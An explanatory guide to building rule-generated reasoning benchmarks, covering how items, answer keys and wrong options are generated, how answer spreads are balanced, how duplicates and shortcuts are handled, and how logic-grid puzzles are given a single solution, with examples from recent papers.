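# How to build rule-generated reasoning benchmarks: computing the answers, writing the wrong options and closing off shortcuts

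## What a rule-generated benchmark is and how one is made

A benchmark is a set of problems that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. For most familiar benchmarks, people wrote or collected the problems and supplied the answers. In a rule-generated benchmark, a computer program generates as many arithmetic, symbolic or logical problems as the builder asks for and works out each answer from the same rules that produced the problem.

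In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) train models on rule-generated problems. They list the usual tools for making them: templates (sentences with blanks to fill), context-free grammars (rules that build long expressions out of shorter ones) and logic programs (facts and rules from which a computer derives whatever follows). One of their example questions is "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" The people in it are fictional, so no model can have read about them, and the program that generated them has a record of every family tie.

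### One item from start to finish

Here is a much smaller problem:

> Start with 7. Double it, add 3, reverse the digits.

An *item* is one problem as given to the model, including any answer options. For example, an item might be to double 7, add 3 and reverse the digits, which gives 14, then 17, then 71. A person could write this item in ten seconds, but a program needs several stages to produce it, and each can go wrong independently.

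The program that makes the items, called the *generator*, starts with the hidden structure, before there is any English. It randomly picks a starting number and a list of operations, here 7 and "double, add 3, reverse", and computes the answer. Its random choices depend on a number called the *seed*, so running the same code with the same seed reproduces the same item, while a new seed gives a new one. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that changes the rules of arithmetic, used five seeds to make five test sets of 405 problems. Each model's scores on the five sets had a standard deviation of less than three percentage points, which is decent evidence that new items need not make a benchmark unstable.

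Next the generator applies the operations in order and saves the last value, 71, as the *key*, the answer recorded as correct. Saving the intermediate values, 14 and 17, also helps the builder work out later where a wrong answer came from. Each of the 4,500 items in the benchmark from *SPARK* (2026) includes its text, its key, the settings that produced it and a difficulty value between 0 and 1.

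Running the steps forward is enough to compute the answer to an arithmetic item. In many logic puzzles, however, the item gives some conditions and the task is to find what satisfies them. For these, the builder needs a *solver*, a program that finds every answer consistent with the conditions.

The next step is *rendering*, which turns the hidden structure into the text or picture that the model gets. "Double it" could also be written as "multiply it by 2", and the whole item could be a formula. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) has one set of logic problems rendered in both English and logical notation. If a model solves the English version but fails the other, the notation is probably the cause, since the logic is the same.

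For a multiple-choice item, the program then adds *distractors*, the wrong options listed with the key. With k options, uniform guessing is right 1/k of the time, which is called the *chance level*. The alternative is *free response*, where the model sees no options and has to produce the answer, 71, itself.

Last, the *scorer* decides whether the model's reply counts as right. Even an answer as simple as 71 can be hard to score, because a model may write "seventy-one" or mention 17 and 71 in the same sentence. O'Brien and colleagues ask for the final number inside a marked box and accept anything within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. Other tasks have many correct answers. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026), a collection of 50 generators, compares sets without regard to order and executes a proposed plan to see whether it works.

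Their interface is a good summary of the whole arrangement: a seed and a difficulty setting go in, and a prompt, a reference answer, a record of the item's properties and a scoring function come out. Some builders put a filter in the middle. In *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of arguments that attack and defend one another, an item is

x = G(τ, ℓ, p, c, s)

where τ is one of 12 tasks, ℓ is one of 15 configurations, p and c are orderings that help settle which argument wins, and s is the seed. The generator proposes a candidate. One set of checks tests whether the candidate contains the kind of reasoning that the task is about, and a symbolic engine computes the outcome. If either step fails, the program throws the candidate away and tries again.

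### Arithmetic, symbolic and logical items

The hidden structure of an arithmetic item consists of numbers and operations on them. A logical item has facts and rules, and the question is usually whether some statement follows from them. "Symbolic" has a broad and a narrow sense. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, use it for any reasoning that can be written in equations, logic or code, and they note that other researchers reserve it for manipulating strings and data structures. The narrow sense is more useful to a benchmark builder because it distinguishes items that the broad sense groups with all the others. A symbolic item in this narrow sense requires the model to transform or rearrange symbols according to rules, whatever the symbols stand for.

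*SPARK* groups its items in a similar way. Its symbolic items chain transformations over symbols and variables. Its logical items chain rules, with irrelevant facts (*distracting premises*) mixed in. A third group contains questions about graphs, such as finding the shortest path between two points.

The item about 7 is both arithmetic and symbolic. Doubling and adding operate on a number's value, whereas reversing operates on its digits, turning 17 into 71.

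### Rules given and rules to be found

The same item also states its rules, so it tests *deduction*, where the model only has to apply them. In a test of *induction*, the model gets worked examples and has to find the rule first.

MatheMagic poses its problems both deductively and inductively, so the results can be compared. One of its nine rules reverses the digits of every number before the calculation and reverses the result afterwards. For example, 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 01, which is 322, so the answer is 223. The deductive prompt explains the rule in words, while the inductive prompt contains only sums worked out under it. With 512 examples and no explanation, GPT-5 got 87.2% right; with the explanation added, it got 96.4%. For the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the figures were about 47% and 77%. Both models are old by now and their absolute scores no longer matter much, but the gap still does,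 because an inductive score depends on both finding the rule and applying it. A builder who reports only that score cannot tell which of the two failed.

### Why builders generate items

One reason to generate items from rules is that a program can produce new ones on the day of the test. Once a test set is public, its questions and answers can end up in the text that later models train on, and a model may then recall an answer it was supposed to work out. The program also computes the answers, so no expert has to solve the items by hand, and the builder can make items harder by changing a number in the code.

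Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, turned these advantages into design principles for a library of more than 100 generators, which they built mainly for training models but also use for testing them:

- *Algorithmic verifiability.* A program can check every answer, with no human judgment.
- *Large solution spaces.* There are many possible answers, so general strategies pay better than memorized or lucky ones. A two-digit answer like 71 has 90 possible values. A true-or-false item has two.
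- *Parametric difficulty control.* Adjustable settings make the items easier or harder in a systematic way.

They also sort the settings into three kinds. *Difficulty parameters* control complexity, such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word. *Structural parameters* determine the kind of problem, such as which types of constraint it contains. *Stylistic parameters* change only the presentation, such as the names, the number formats and the story around the problem. For the item about 7, the number of steps would be a difficulty parameter, the choice of permitted operations a structural one, and the choice between "double it" and "multiply it by 2" a stylistic one. In the library's task of adding a chain of numbers, the easy setting has two to six numbers of one to four digits, and the hard setting has five to eight numbers of four to six digits.

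The sorting is useful, but the categories overlap. Stojanovski and colleagues count the depth of a proof as structural, yet deeper proofs are usually harder. An earlier paper on Sileo and colleagues' collection, also titled *Reasoning Core* (2026), uses a single difficulty number to control settings such as proof depth, the number of variables and the length of plans. (The difficulty number can be fractional. When a setting must be a whole number, the program rounds up or down at random, so 2.5 steps means two steps in some items and three in others.) Changing such a setting changes the structure of the items, but whether models then find them harder has to be measured. *ArgGYM* describes its 15 configurations as increasing in structural richness and doesn't claim that their difficulty is calibrated.

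The assumption that style is harmless also needs testing. O'Brien and colleagues tried four wordings of their instructions, and the scores of one model, Llama3 8B, had a standard deviation of 9 to 14 points across wordings but two points or less across seeds.

Correctness is another claimed advantage of synthetic generation, but it cannot be taken for granted because it depends on the code being right and the text matching it. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) states that synthetic generation "ensures correctness", and Kabra and colleagues similarly call such data verifiable by construction. However, Sileo and colleagues confirmed material defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks.

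### RuleTaker, an early logical example

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced the datasets used for the RuleTaker models. Its scores are now out of date, but the basic recipe for logical items has changed little since.

Each example has three parts: a context, a statement and an answer. The context contains facts ("Bob is big", "Bob is round") and rules ("Big people are rough", "All rough people are green"). The statement "Bob is green" is true because Bob is big, which makes him rough, which makes him green. The statement "Bob is kind" cannot be proved, because the only rule about kindness requires someone to be young and round, and nothing in the context establishes that Bob is young. Its answer is still "false", because Clark and colleagues adopt the *closed-world assumption*, under which any statement that cannot be proved counts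 as false. Without this assumption, the answer would be "unknown".

The generator first writes a random theory of up to 16 facts and nine rules. It then applies the rules until nothing new follows, and keeps the proof of each conclusion. It discards theories that contradict themselves or whose longest proof is too short. From each remaining theory, it picks true statements at each depth and adds an equal number of false ones. Depth is the number of inference steps in the shortest proof. A theory of depth d yields up to 4(d + 1) questions, half of them true. Templates then turn everything into simple English.

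After training on such items, RoBERTa, a language model of the time, answered 99% of new ones correctly. A version trained on proofs of at most three steps still answered 97.6% of five-step questions correctly. Clark and colleagues said that the model reproduced the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner, but left open whether it was "reasoning".

Their own results support this caution. They also trained a version only on questions that can be answered by looking up a stated fact. It learned to call everything false unless it was stated in the context, and it scored about 10% on questions that needed four-step proofs. But on the largest of four hand-written rule sets about electrical circuits, it scored 91.9%, while the version trained on the deepest proofs scored 76.7%. Since it never chained two rules together, it could score that high only because most of the answers there happened to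 match the ones its habit produced.

### When a high score means that the model applied the rules

So a model can score well without applying the rules, and anyone who builds or judges such a benchmark has to ask when a high score shows that the model did apply them. Builders often leave this question unanswered. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in the review *Measuring what Matters* (2025) came with a justification for treating them as a valid measure of something important.

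A *wrong key* can make the score misleading. If the generator computes the wrong value, or the text describes different steps from those the code carried out, a model earns the point by matching the mistake. Such errors are easy to make. A sample prompt in MatheMagic's appendix swaps the digits 1 and 7 and gives 210 as the result of 10 × 3. The paper's definition also applies the swap to the result, so the answer should be 270.

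The item may also have a *second right answer*. Suppose an inductive item shows only that 2 + 2 = 4 and then asks for 3 + 2. The answer is 5 if "+" has its usual meaning and 6 if it means multiplication, and both rules fit the example. O'Brien and colleagues concede that several rules may fit even a large number of examples in their inductive setting. If the answer key lists only one of the right answers, the score partly measures whether the model's answer follows the rule the builder preferred.

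A benchmark may also have a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the key without the reasoning that the item is meant to test. The habit of answering "false" in the circuit problems was one. MatheMagic has another. In about a fifth of its problems, the ordinary answer is also right under the altered rule, so all but the smallest model scored between 17% and 20% when given neither a rule nor any examples.

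In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) describe two general ways a model can reach a right answer without reasoning. It can recall text it has seen before, or it can pick an option it associates with the words of the question. They conclude that evaluators should grade the written steps instead of relying on the final answer alone.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tried something like this on hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that were not rule-generated. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers counted as correct came from guessing, numerical search or other methods they judged invalid. The exact figures are uncertain because their automatic judge agreed with human experts on only about three in four solutions. It also missed many of the cases the experts had flagged, so the true rates are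 probably higher.

People can also disagree about what counts as invalid. In one case from Ren and colleagues, the task was to find six consecutive primes from their product. The model took the sixth root of the product to estimate the primes' size, then tried primes nearby. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it replaces the number theory the problem was meant to test, but many people would call it a sensible method. Validity is easier to judge in a rule-generated benchmark, because the rules are explicit and the intended steps are recorded, but the builder still has to decide which other ways of reaching the correct answer are acceptable.

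The three faults affect scores differently. A wrong key or a second right answer mostly lowers the scores of models that followed the rules, so a builder may notice the fault when a strong model keeps "failing" easy items. A shortcut raises the scores of models that didn't follow the rules, which a builder can mistake for success.

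## Sampling problems and controlling the spread of answers

The simplest shortcut is to ignore the item and always give the most common answer. A model can beat chance this way if one answer is more common than the others. How common each answer is depends on how the generator draws its problems, including what it draws first.

### Problem first, answer first or solution first

The generator made the item about 7 *problem first*. It drew the problem and then computed the answer:

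```
start = random whole number from 4 to 48
steps = double, add 3, reverse the digits
key   = result of applying the steps to start
```

The limits 4 and 48 keep every key to two digits. In this order the builder controls everything the model reads, such as how often each starting number appears, but the rules determine how the answers are distributed. Doubling a number and adding 3 always gives an odd result, so after the reversal every key starts with an odd digit. Only 45 of the 90 two-digit numbers can be the key, and anyone who notices this doubles their chance of guessing it.

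An *answer-first* generator draws the key and works backwards to a problem that yields it:

```
key   = random choice from the answers the builder wants
steps = random list of operations
value = key
for each step, from the last to the first:
    value = undo the step    (if impossible, draw new steps)
start = value
```

Starting from the answer 71, the generator reverses the digits to get 17, subtracts 3 to get 14, and halves that to get 7. From 81 it gets 18, then 15, which can't be halved to a whole number, so it has to try other steps. If it drew a different answer instead, answers with even first digits would disappear again. The builder now controls the answers, but the starting numbers and the mix of operations depend on which steps can be undone.

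Working backwards from the answer is also sometimes much easier. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) describes 400 generators for training models, one of which sets integration problems. It draws a random function, differentiates it, and gives the model the derivative to integrate. If it drew the function to be integrated directly, the integral might not be expressible in elementary functions. Sileo and colleagues similarly build systems of equations around whole-number solutions chosen in advance. The drawback is that working backwards produces a peculiar sample of problems. For example, derivatives of small random expressions needn't resemble the functions that people integrate in textbooks or engineering.

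A *solution-first* generator is useful when the answer is a whole arrangement, such as a filled-in grid:

```
solution = random complete grid
item     = solution with some cells hidden
key      = solution
```

For Sudoku, Zeng and colleagues start with a solved grid, shuffle its rows, columns and symbols in ways that keep it valid, and hide random cells, so the program never has to solve a puzzle. They use the same method for routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. The generator puts the points in a random order, draws an arrow from each point to the next, and adds more arrows at random.

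Every such item has at least one solution and may have several, since the extra arrows can open other routes and a grid with too many hidden cells can be filled in more than one way. The scorer in Zeng and colleagues' library therefore accepts any grid or route that obeys the rules. *ClassicLogic* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games, instead removes clues one at a time and runs solvers after each removal. The builder also has to choose the question carefully, because every key would be "yes" if the network item asked whether a complete route exists.

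### Why uniform sampling fails

Problem-first generation still needs a method for sampling problems. Sampling uniformly from all possible problems usually produces a very poor benchmark.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, show this with SimpleLogic, a set of logic problems about whether Alice has some property. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, lists some as facts about Alice, and has up to four rules per adjective. Each rule has one to three conditions, as in "If quaint and tame, then messy". Over 99.99% of uniformly drawn problems have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

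This happens because nearly all possible problems are as large as the limits allow. With 30 adjectives there are about 120,000 possible rules, so each rule added to the list multiplies the number of possible problems by about that number. The same is true of arithmetic chains. If a generator draws uniformly from all lists of one to six operations, with ten operations to choose from, 90% of its items have six steps.

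The remedy is to choose a problem's size before its contents. Zhang and colleagues' problem-first method, Rule-Priority, draws the number of adjectives uniformly, then the numbers of facts and rules, then the facts and rules themselves. Their answer-first method, Label-Priority, starts by deciding which adjectives are true of Alice. It then arranges the adjectives in layers, gives each adjective above the bottom layer a rule whose conditions have the same truth value as the adjective, and adds random rules that don't contradict the chosen truth values. Both methods can produce every problem in the space, but the frequency of each problem differs greatly between them, and a model trained on either method's problems failed on many of the other's.

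Even a sensible spread of problems can give a lopsided spread of answers. Suppose an item asks for the last digit of the product of two digits, each drawn at random from 0 to 9. The answer is 0 for 27 of the 100 possible pairs: 19 in which at least one digit is 0, and eight in which one digit is 5 and the other is 2, 4, 6 or 8. Always answering 0 would therefore score about 27%, compared with the 10% chance level that ten possible answers suggest.

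| Last digit of the product | Pairs out of 100 | Share to keep for an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 4/27 |
| 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 12 each | 1/3 |
| 5 | 9 | 4/9 |
| 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 4 each | all |

If a question asks for the last digit of the product of two random digits from 0 to 9, a model that always answers 0 gets 27%. If it asks whether the product is odd or even, always answering "even" gets 75%, because the product is odd only when both digits are odd. A builder who doesn't correct the spread of answers should at least compare scores with the best constant guess instead of with 1/k, where k is the number of possible answers.

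### Rejection sampling and stratified sampling

In *rejection sampling*, the generator draws a problem as before, computes its key and discards some problems, more often when the key is common. The last column of the table gives the share to keep for each key. Out of every 100 problems drawn, the generator keeps four with each key, which makes 40 kept and 60 discarded.

If there are K possible answers and the rarest has probability p, the generator keeps a fraction K × p of the problems it draws. For the digit product, that is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. If there are 100 possible answers and the rarest turns up once in a million draws, the generator keeps one problem in 10,000.

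In *stratified sampling*, the builder sets a quota for each answer or kind of problem and fills each quota separately. A set of 1,000 digit products would have 100 for each last digit. With so few possible digit pairs, the program can group them by answer and draw from each group without discarding any. When there are many possible problems, it may have to keep drawing until the rarest quota is full, unless it can choose the answer first and build a problem to match.

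But filling a quota can mean repeating problems. Only four pairs have a product ending in 1 (1 × 1, 3 × 7, 7 × 3 and 9 × 9), so the 100 items for that answer would contain each pair about 25 times. A balanced set without repeats can have at most 40 items. Two-digit numbers would give more pairs for each answer, but the raw percentages would stay the same, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors. Balancing also raises the share of items that pair two odd digits from a quarter to half.

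Quotas for kinds of problem have a less obvious weakness, which shows up in *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026). *BDH-CQ* tests a small model on inductive colored-grid puzzles, which are not strictly rule-generated because GPT-5.6 wrote them. Without quotas, GPT-5.6 wrote about 80 rotation puzzles for every three about gravity and stacking. Engdahl and colleagues therefore requested roughly equal numbers for 16 kinds of transformation and got 1,131 puzzles.

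Their model solved 2.9% of the generated gravity puzzles but 80% to 100% of those written by people. The quota fixed the number of gravity puzzles, but what they were like still depended on who wrote them. The same can happen with programs, since two generators for the same kind of problem may produce very different examples.

### Reversible rules

Changing the question often takes less work than discarding problems. If the item asks for the last digit of the *sum* of the two digits, each answer occurs in exactly 10 of the 100 pairs, because for any first digit, each second digit gives a different answer.

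A rule that never sends two inputs to the same output is called *one-to-one*. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A2RBench*, require this of every rule in their benchmark, which tests induction. A language model writes each rule as a program f, together with a second program g that should undo it. The pipeline then runs both and checks that

g(f(x)) = x

for the inputs it uses. If two inputs a and b had the same output, then a = g(f(a)) = g(f(b)) = b, so they would have to be the same input. Taking the remainder after division by 10 fails the test, since 15, 25 and 35 all give 5 and no program can tell which one it came from.

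Ma and colleagues require reversible rules mainly so that a program can catch faulty code. If every input is equally likely, reversibility also makes every reachable output equally likely. For example, "double, add 3, reverse" turns the 45 starting numbers into 45 different keys, so all the keys are equally common. They still all begin with an odd digit, because reversibility doesn't guarantee that a rule can reach every possible answer.

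The check also covers only the inputs it tests. Ma and colleagues prove that a rule is one-to-one wherever the equation holds, but the program tests a limited set of inputs and they assume the equation holds for the rest. Reversing digits passes for 17 but fails for 170, which becomes 071, or 71, and then reverses to 17. A test set with no numbers ending in 0 would miss this failure. It can't occur in the running example, because the number to be reversed is always odd. The check also doesn't establish that the worked examples fit only one rule, which is a separate problem.

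The bigger drawback is that the requirement excludes rules that send many inputs to the same answer, such as counting, finding the largest number and answering yes or no. Ma and colleagues leave such rules to future work, and a benchmark that needs them has to control the spread of its answers by sampling.

### Making items harder

Besides the number of steps, proof depth and the number of variables, builders often control the size of the search space, the number of candidate answers a solver might have to consider. Increasing any of these may not make an item harder.

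Steps can cancel out. Two reversals in a row turn 17 into 71 and back into 17, so an item with six steps may need only four. A step can also do nothing. For five of the 45 starting numbers, the number before the reversal is 11, 33, 55, 77 or 99, so a model that skips the reversal still gets the item right. A generator can detect both cases from the intermediate values and reject those items.

The size of the search space can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. In Zeng and colleagues' route problems, difficulty level d has d + 3 points, so the number of possible orders grows from six at level 0 to more than 3.6 million at level 7. But extra arrows between points may create more valid routes, so a larger network can be easier than a smaller one with few arrows.

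Zeng and colleagues' principle for choosing the controls is that anyone who can solve every problem at one level should be able to solve every problem at the level below. Sorting satisfies this principle, because one can turn a list of nine numbers into a list of ten by adding a new smallest number at the front, and sorting the ten also sorts the nine. The principle is a sound way to order the levels, but it concerns all the problems at each level, so a typical random item from the higher level may still be no harder than one from the level below.

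Builders can also measure how hard each candidate problem is and reject the easy ones. In *ABD* (2026), the model has to find one rule for exceptions that works in several small imaginary worlds. The generator measures the worlds' difficulty both individually and as a set, because worlds that are hard individually can still make an easy set. *ClassicLogic* compares its formal difficulty measure with the performance of a solver that uses human-style strategies. This is a reasonable first test, though the puzzles that are hard for language models may differ from those that are hard for the solver.

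Edge cases can be easier than a benchmark builder expects. For A2RBench, Ma and colleagues expanded 72 rules into 631 further problems by supplying new inputs, first ordinary ones, then edge cases, then complex or deliberately awkward ones. On the first batch of edge cases, the models' accuracy rose to 54.8%, nearly three times the baseline. Ma and colleagues think this happened because highly structured inputs leave fewer plausible rules. The edge cases may also have been easier because they include empty grids and repeated elements, which many rearrangements leave unchanged.

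Filters can change the mix of difficulties after the builder has set it. Sileo and colleagues draw examples uniformly across difficulty levels but discard those that exceed a length limit. Discarding them is sensible for training data, because truncating a long example would cut off its answer. But if harder items are longer, the filter removes more items from the hardest levels, so it's worth recounting the items at each level after filtering.

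### Crossed designs

Settings that control difficulty also tend to change together. Engdahl and colleagues made one series of puzzles, with a fixed program, in which objects rest on one another. Their model's accuracy fell from 80% with one object resting on another to 27.5% with a chain of eight. The longer chains also had more objects, so either the depth of the chain or the number of objects could explain the drop. The model solved all 40 puzzles with three independently moving objects, which suggests that having three objects isn't enough to cause errors, but there was no such control for eight.

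A *crossed design* avoids this by combining every value of each setting with every value of the others. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, uses one to test counting. The model reads a passage and answers a question such as "How many cats are in the passage?" There are six counts, three settings for distracting mentions of similar animals, four passage lengths and three spacings:

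6 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 216 conditions

With 20 passages per condition, the benchmark has 4,320 prompts. Each passage length has 1,080 of them, with the same mix of counts, distracting animals and spacings. If accuracy is lower on long passages, differences in the other three settings cannot be the reason.

Crossing more settings quickly increases the number of conditions. A fifth setting with four values would raise it to 864. The design works well for averages over many conditions, but 20 prompts are too few to judge a single one. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for one condition, compared with 1.5 points for the 1,080 prompts of one length.

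### When difficulty predicts the answer

Garcia's crossing makes passage length useless for guessing the count. But the count is both the correct answer and an obvious measure of difficulty. The six counts are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, with 720 prompts each. A model that answers "1" to everything scores 100% on the smallest count, zero on the rest and 16.7% overall. A chart of accuracy by count would make it look as if the model can count only when the task is easy.

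Garcia cites earlier work that supports this concern. Accuracy fell as counts grew, but it also tracked how often each number appeared in the training text. To separate these two effects, a builder could ask whether the passage has more cats than dogs, with "yes" and "no" equally common at every count. Passage length and spacing are also safer measures of difficulty here, because the same six answers appear equally often at each length and spacing.

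In SimpleLogic the problem is harder to remove. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with more rules are more often "true". Among the Rule-Priority problems with 80 rules, 92.7% were "true". Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in their Label-Priority problems, so deciding the truth values first doesn't solve this.

They removed the pattern by discarding problems. If a share q of the problems with a given number of rules are true, balancing them means generating

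1 / (2 × min(q, 1 − q))

times as many as one keeps. At 92.7% that is about seven, and 2,322 problems shrink to 339. To balance all problems with up to 80 rules without changing how common each number of rules was, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many problems as they needed, 5.6 million in all, which took 20 hours on a 40-core machine. Going up to 110 rules would have taken more than 100 times as many.

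Balancing several features at once requires generating even more problems. Of the problems with 15 facts, 90.8% were true, so getting equal numbers of true and false problems means generating 5.5 times as many as are kept. Among those whose rules also had a particular average length, 97.5% were true and the factor was 20. When the number of rules was also fixed at 58, 99.1% were true and the factor was 55.6.

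RuleTaker's method avoids part of this work by making half the statements about each set of facts and rules true, so no property of the set as a whole, including its size, can predict the answer. However, questions from the same set are not independent, and a statement's wording could still help predict its answer.

### Duplicates

A new seed can produce a duplicate item. If a generator draws 100 times from the 100 pairs of digits, it gets about 63 different pairs on average. With the steps fixed, the running example has 45 possible items, no matter how many seeds the builder tries.

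Real pools have the same problem. Engdahl and colleagues removed 24% of their generated puzzles as duplicates, mostly from two of the 16 kinds, and further batches added few new forms of those two. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), several language models wrote 420 questions, but only 346 were distinct. Repeats make a benchmark look more precise than it is. If a model always gets both copies of a question right or both wrong, confidence intervals calculated from 420 questions should be at least 10% wider.

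Comparing the text of the items is not enough to find repeats, because "double it" and "multiply it by 2" can hide the same problem. *SpatialEvo* (2026), which generates questions about the layout of scenes, compares a signature made from the type of task and its settings. It sorts pairs whose order doesn't matter and preserves the order where it does. For arithmetic, 3 × 7 and 7 × 3 would share a signature, while 7 − 3 and 3 − 7 would not. (A builder might reasonably keep both products, if the order of the factors is something the benchmark should vary.)

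How to handle near-duplicates is a matter of judgment. The 703 problems in A2RBench's main set use 72 rules, so a model that has seen one problem may have an advantage on others with the same rule. When Ma and colleagues used the problems for training, they kept all versions of a rule together in either the training set or the validation set.

Removing duplicates can also undo the balancing. In the set of 1,000 digit products with 100 for each last digit, it leaves only about four items ending in 1 but about 26 ending in 0, so always answering 0 again scores about 27%. The builder should remove duplicates before balancing the answers, then recount the answers in the finished set.

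## Making sure that exactly one answer is right

The item about 7 has one right answer because doubling, adding 3 and reversing the digits each have one result. But a logic puzzle may have two solutions, and a number sequence may fit two rules. Even the item about 7 can have two right options if it is made multiple-choice.

### Building a puzzle with one solution

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) generated 1,000 logic grid puzzles with a method that is a good model for other puzzles. Each puzzle has N houses in a row and M attributes, such as name and drink. Each attribute has N values, one for each house. The clues connect values with houses or with one another, as in "The musician drinks tea".

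The generator works solution first:

1. It picks M attributes and fills in the grid at random.
2. It writes down every clue that is true of this grid, using a fixed list of clue types. A clue may give a value's house, say that two values share a house, or say that one value is directly left of another.
3. It picks a clue and asks a solver whether the other clues still allow only one grid. If they do, it deletes the clue.
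4. It repeats step 3 until it can't delete any more clues.

The full list of clues has exactly one solution because it gives the position of every value. The generator deletes a clue only if the remaining clues still have exactly one solution, so the finished puzzle does too.

The example puzzle in Lin and colleagues' prompt is small enough to work by hand. It has three houses, numbered from left to right:

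| House | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Arnold | Peter | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |

The full list of true clues is long, but six are enough to show the method:

- A: Arnold lives in house 1.
- B: Peter lives in house 2.
- C: The tea drinker lives in house 1.
- D: The water drinker lives in house 2.
- E: Arnold is directly left of the water drinker.
- F: The water drinker is directly left of the milk drinker.

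Suppose the generator tries deleting A, C and D first. It can delete all three because B, E and F are enough to solve the puzzle. The water drinker has a neighbor on the left (E) and another on the right (F), so the water is in house 2. That puts Arnold in house 1 and the milk in house 3. Peter is in house 2, so Eric is in house 3, and the tea is left for Arnold.

After that, every remaining clue is necessary:

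| Clue deleted | Grids that fit the other two | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | Peter and Eric can swap |
| E | 4 | Arnold and Eric can swap, and the drinks can be tea, water, milk or water, milk, tea |
| F | 2 | Tea and milk can swap |

B, E and F are the clues in Lin and colleagues' prompt. If the generator had tried deleting E and F first, it would have removed those two and kept A, B, C and D. That puzzle also has exactly one solution, but it takes almost no reasoning because each clue gives a position. To avoid such puzzles, Lin and colleagues make the generator more likely to try deleting clues that give a position.

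The example also shows that the final set is minimal only in a weak sense. No single clue can be removed, but deleting clues in a different order might have left fewer.

### A mistake in the printed procedure

Lin and colleagues describe deleting clues until no more can be removed without allowing a second solution, but their printed pseudocode has a "break" that ends the loop after the first successful deletion. A program copied from it would produce puzzles that pass any test for a single solution but keep nearly all of their position clues, which the model could read off.

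The released puzzles must have come from different code. Their sizes range evenly from two to six houses and two to six attributes, so the position clues alone would average 16 per puzzle, but they average only 10.4 clues of all types.

Removing the "break" doesn't fix the pseudocode, because the loop would then continue until the list of clues was empty. That never happens, since an empty list allows every grid. This version works:

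```
clues = every clue that is true of the solution
for each clue, in random order:
    if the other remaining clues allow only one grid:
        delete the clue
```

The program needs only one pass through the clues. A clue that was necessary when the program tested it stays necessary after the program deletes others, because deleting a clue never rules out a grid.

The generator in *The Bicameral Model* (Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu, 2026) adds random clues until a solver finds exactly one solution, then deletes the clues that later ones have made redundant. It goes back to the first clue after every deletion, which is harmless but unnecessary, because a clue that was needed before a deletion is still needed after it.

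In either method, the solver only has to look for a grid that satisfies the clues and differs from the generator's stored solution, instead of listing every solution. If it proves that no such grid exists, the stored solution is unique. If it runs out of time, the generator should keep the clue, because there may still be a second solution.

### Measuring the size and difficulty of a puzzle

The N values of one attribute can go into the N houses in N! orders, where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. With M attributes, the number of possible grids is

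(N!)^M

Three houses and two attributes give (3 × 2 × 1)² = 36 possible grids. Extra houses increase the number faster than extra attributes do. With the same 12 cells to fill in, three houses with four attributes give 1,296 grids, while four houses with three attributes give 13,824.

The formula doesn't account for the clues, so the puzzle with clues A to D and the puzzle with B, E and F both have 36 possible grids, even though the second takes more thought. Lin and colleagues therefore also measure difficulty by the number of conflicts in Z3, a widely used solver. A conflict occurs when Z3 reaches a contradiction and has to backtrack. The count can vary between runs, so they average it over 32 runs. A puzzle without conflicts can usually be solved by a simple chain of deductions, while one with many requires trying out assumptions and withdrawing them. The conflict count is a better guide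 to difficulty than the number of grids, at least for a solver.

A builder can check uniqueness even when a puzzle allows a large number of grids, because a solver can rule out many at once. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, used Lin and colleagues' method to make 400 bigger puzzles. The largest have eight houses and ten attributes, which allows about 10⁴⁶ grids.

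### When a published puzzle seems to have two solutions

The solver checks the hidden structure, but the model reads the text, so the text has to include every condition that the solver uses. Lin and colleagues' prompt states that the houses are numbered from left to right. Without that phrase, the numbers might run from right to left, and clues B, E and F would then put Eric and the milk in house 1 and Arnold and the tea in house 3. The solver would not find this second solution, because its version of the puzzle fixes the direction.

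The opposite can also happen. A sound puzzle can seem to have two solutions because somebody's program has misread it.

In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a reasoning method on ZebraLogic puzzles of four sizes. They had no answer key, so they computed the answers with their own solver. They excluded puzzles that had more than one solution or whose clues their program couldn't parse, and kept 35. ZebraLogic has 160 puzzles of those sizes, but they don't report how many they started with or how many they dropped for each reason, so the small number kept doesn't show that many ZebraLogic puzzles are ambiguous.

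Parsing errors are a more likely explanation. Lin and colleagues' procedure leaves no spare clues, so a program that misses even one will always find a second solution. The table of deleted clues shows this for the small puzzle.

Skaisgiris and colleagues provide better evidence, because they ran all 1,000 puzzles. In their system, a language model translates the clues for a solver. If the solver finds several solutions, the system treats this as a translation error and tells the model to revise its work. The best version got 979 puzzles right. Skaisgiris and colleagues traced the 21 failures:

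- In 16 cases, the model left out the translation or got it wrong.
- In three, the solver found the right solution, but the program garbled it when converting it back.
- In two, the wording of a clue was ambiguous. One puzzle, for example, left it unclear whether "cat" meant someone's animal or someone's pet.

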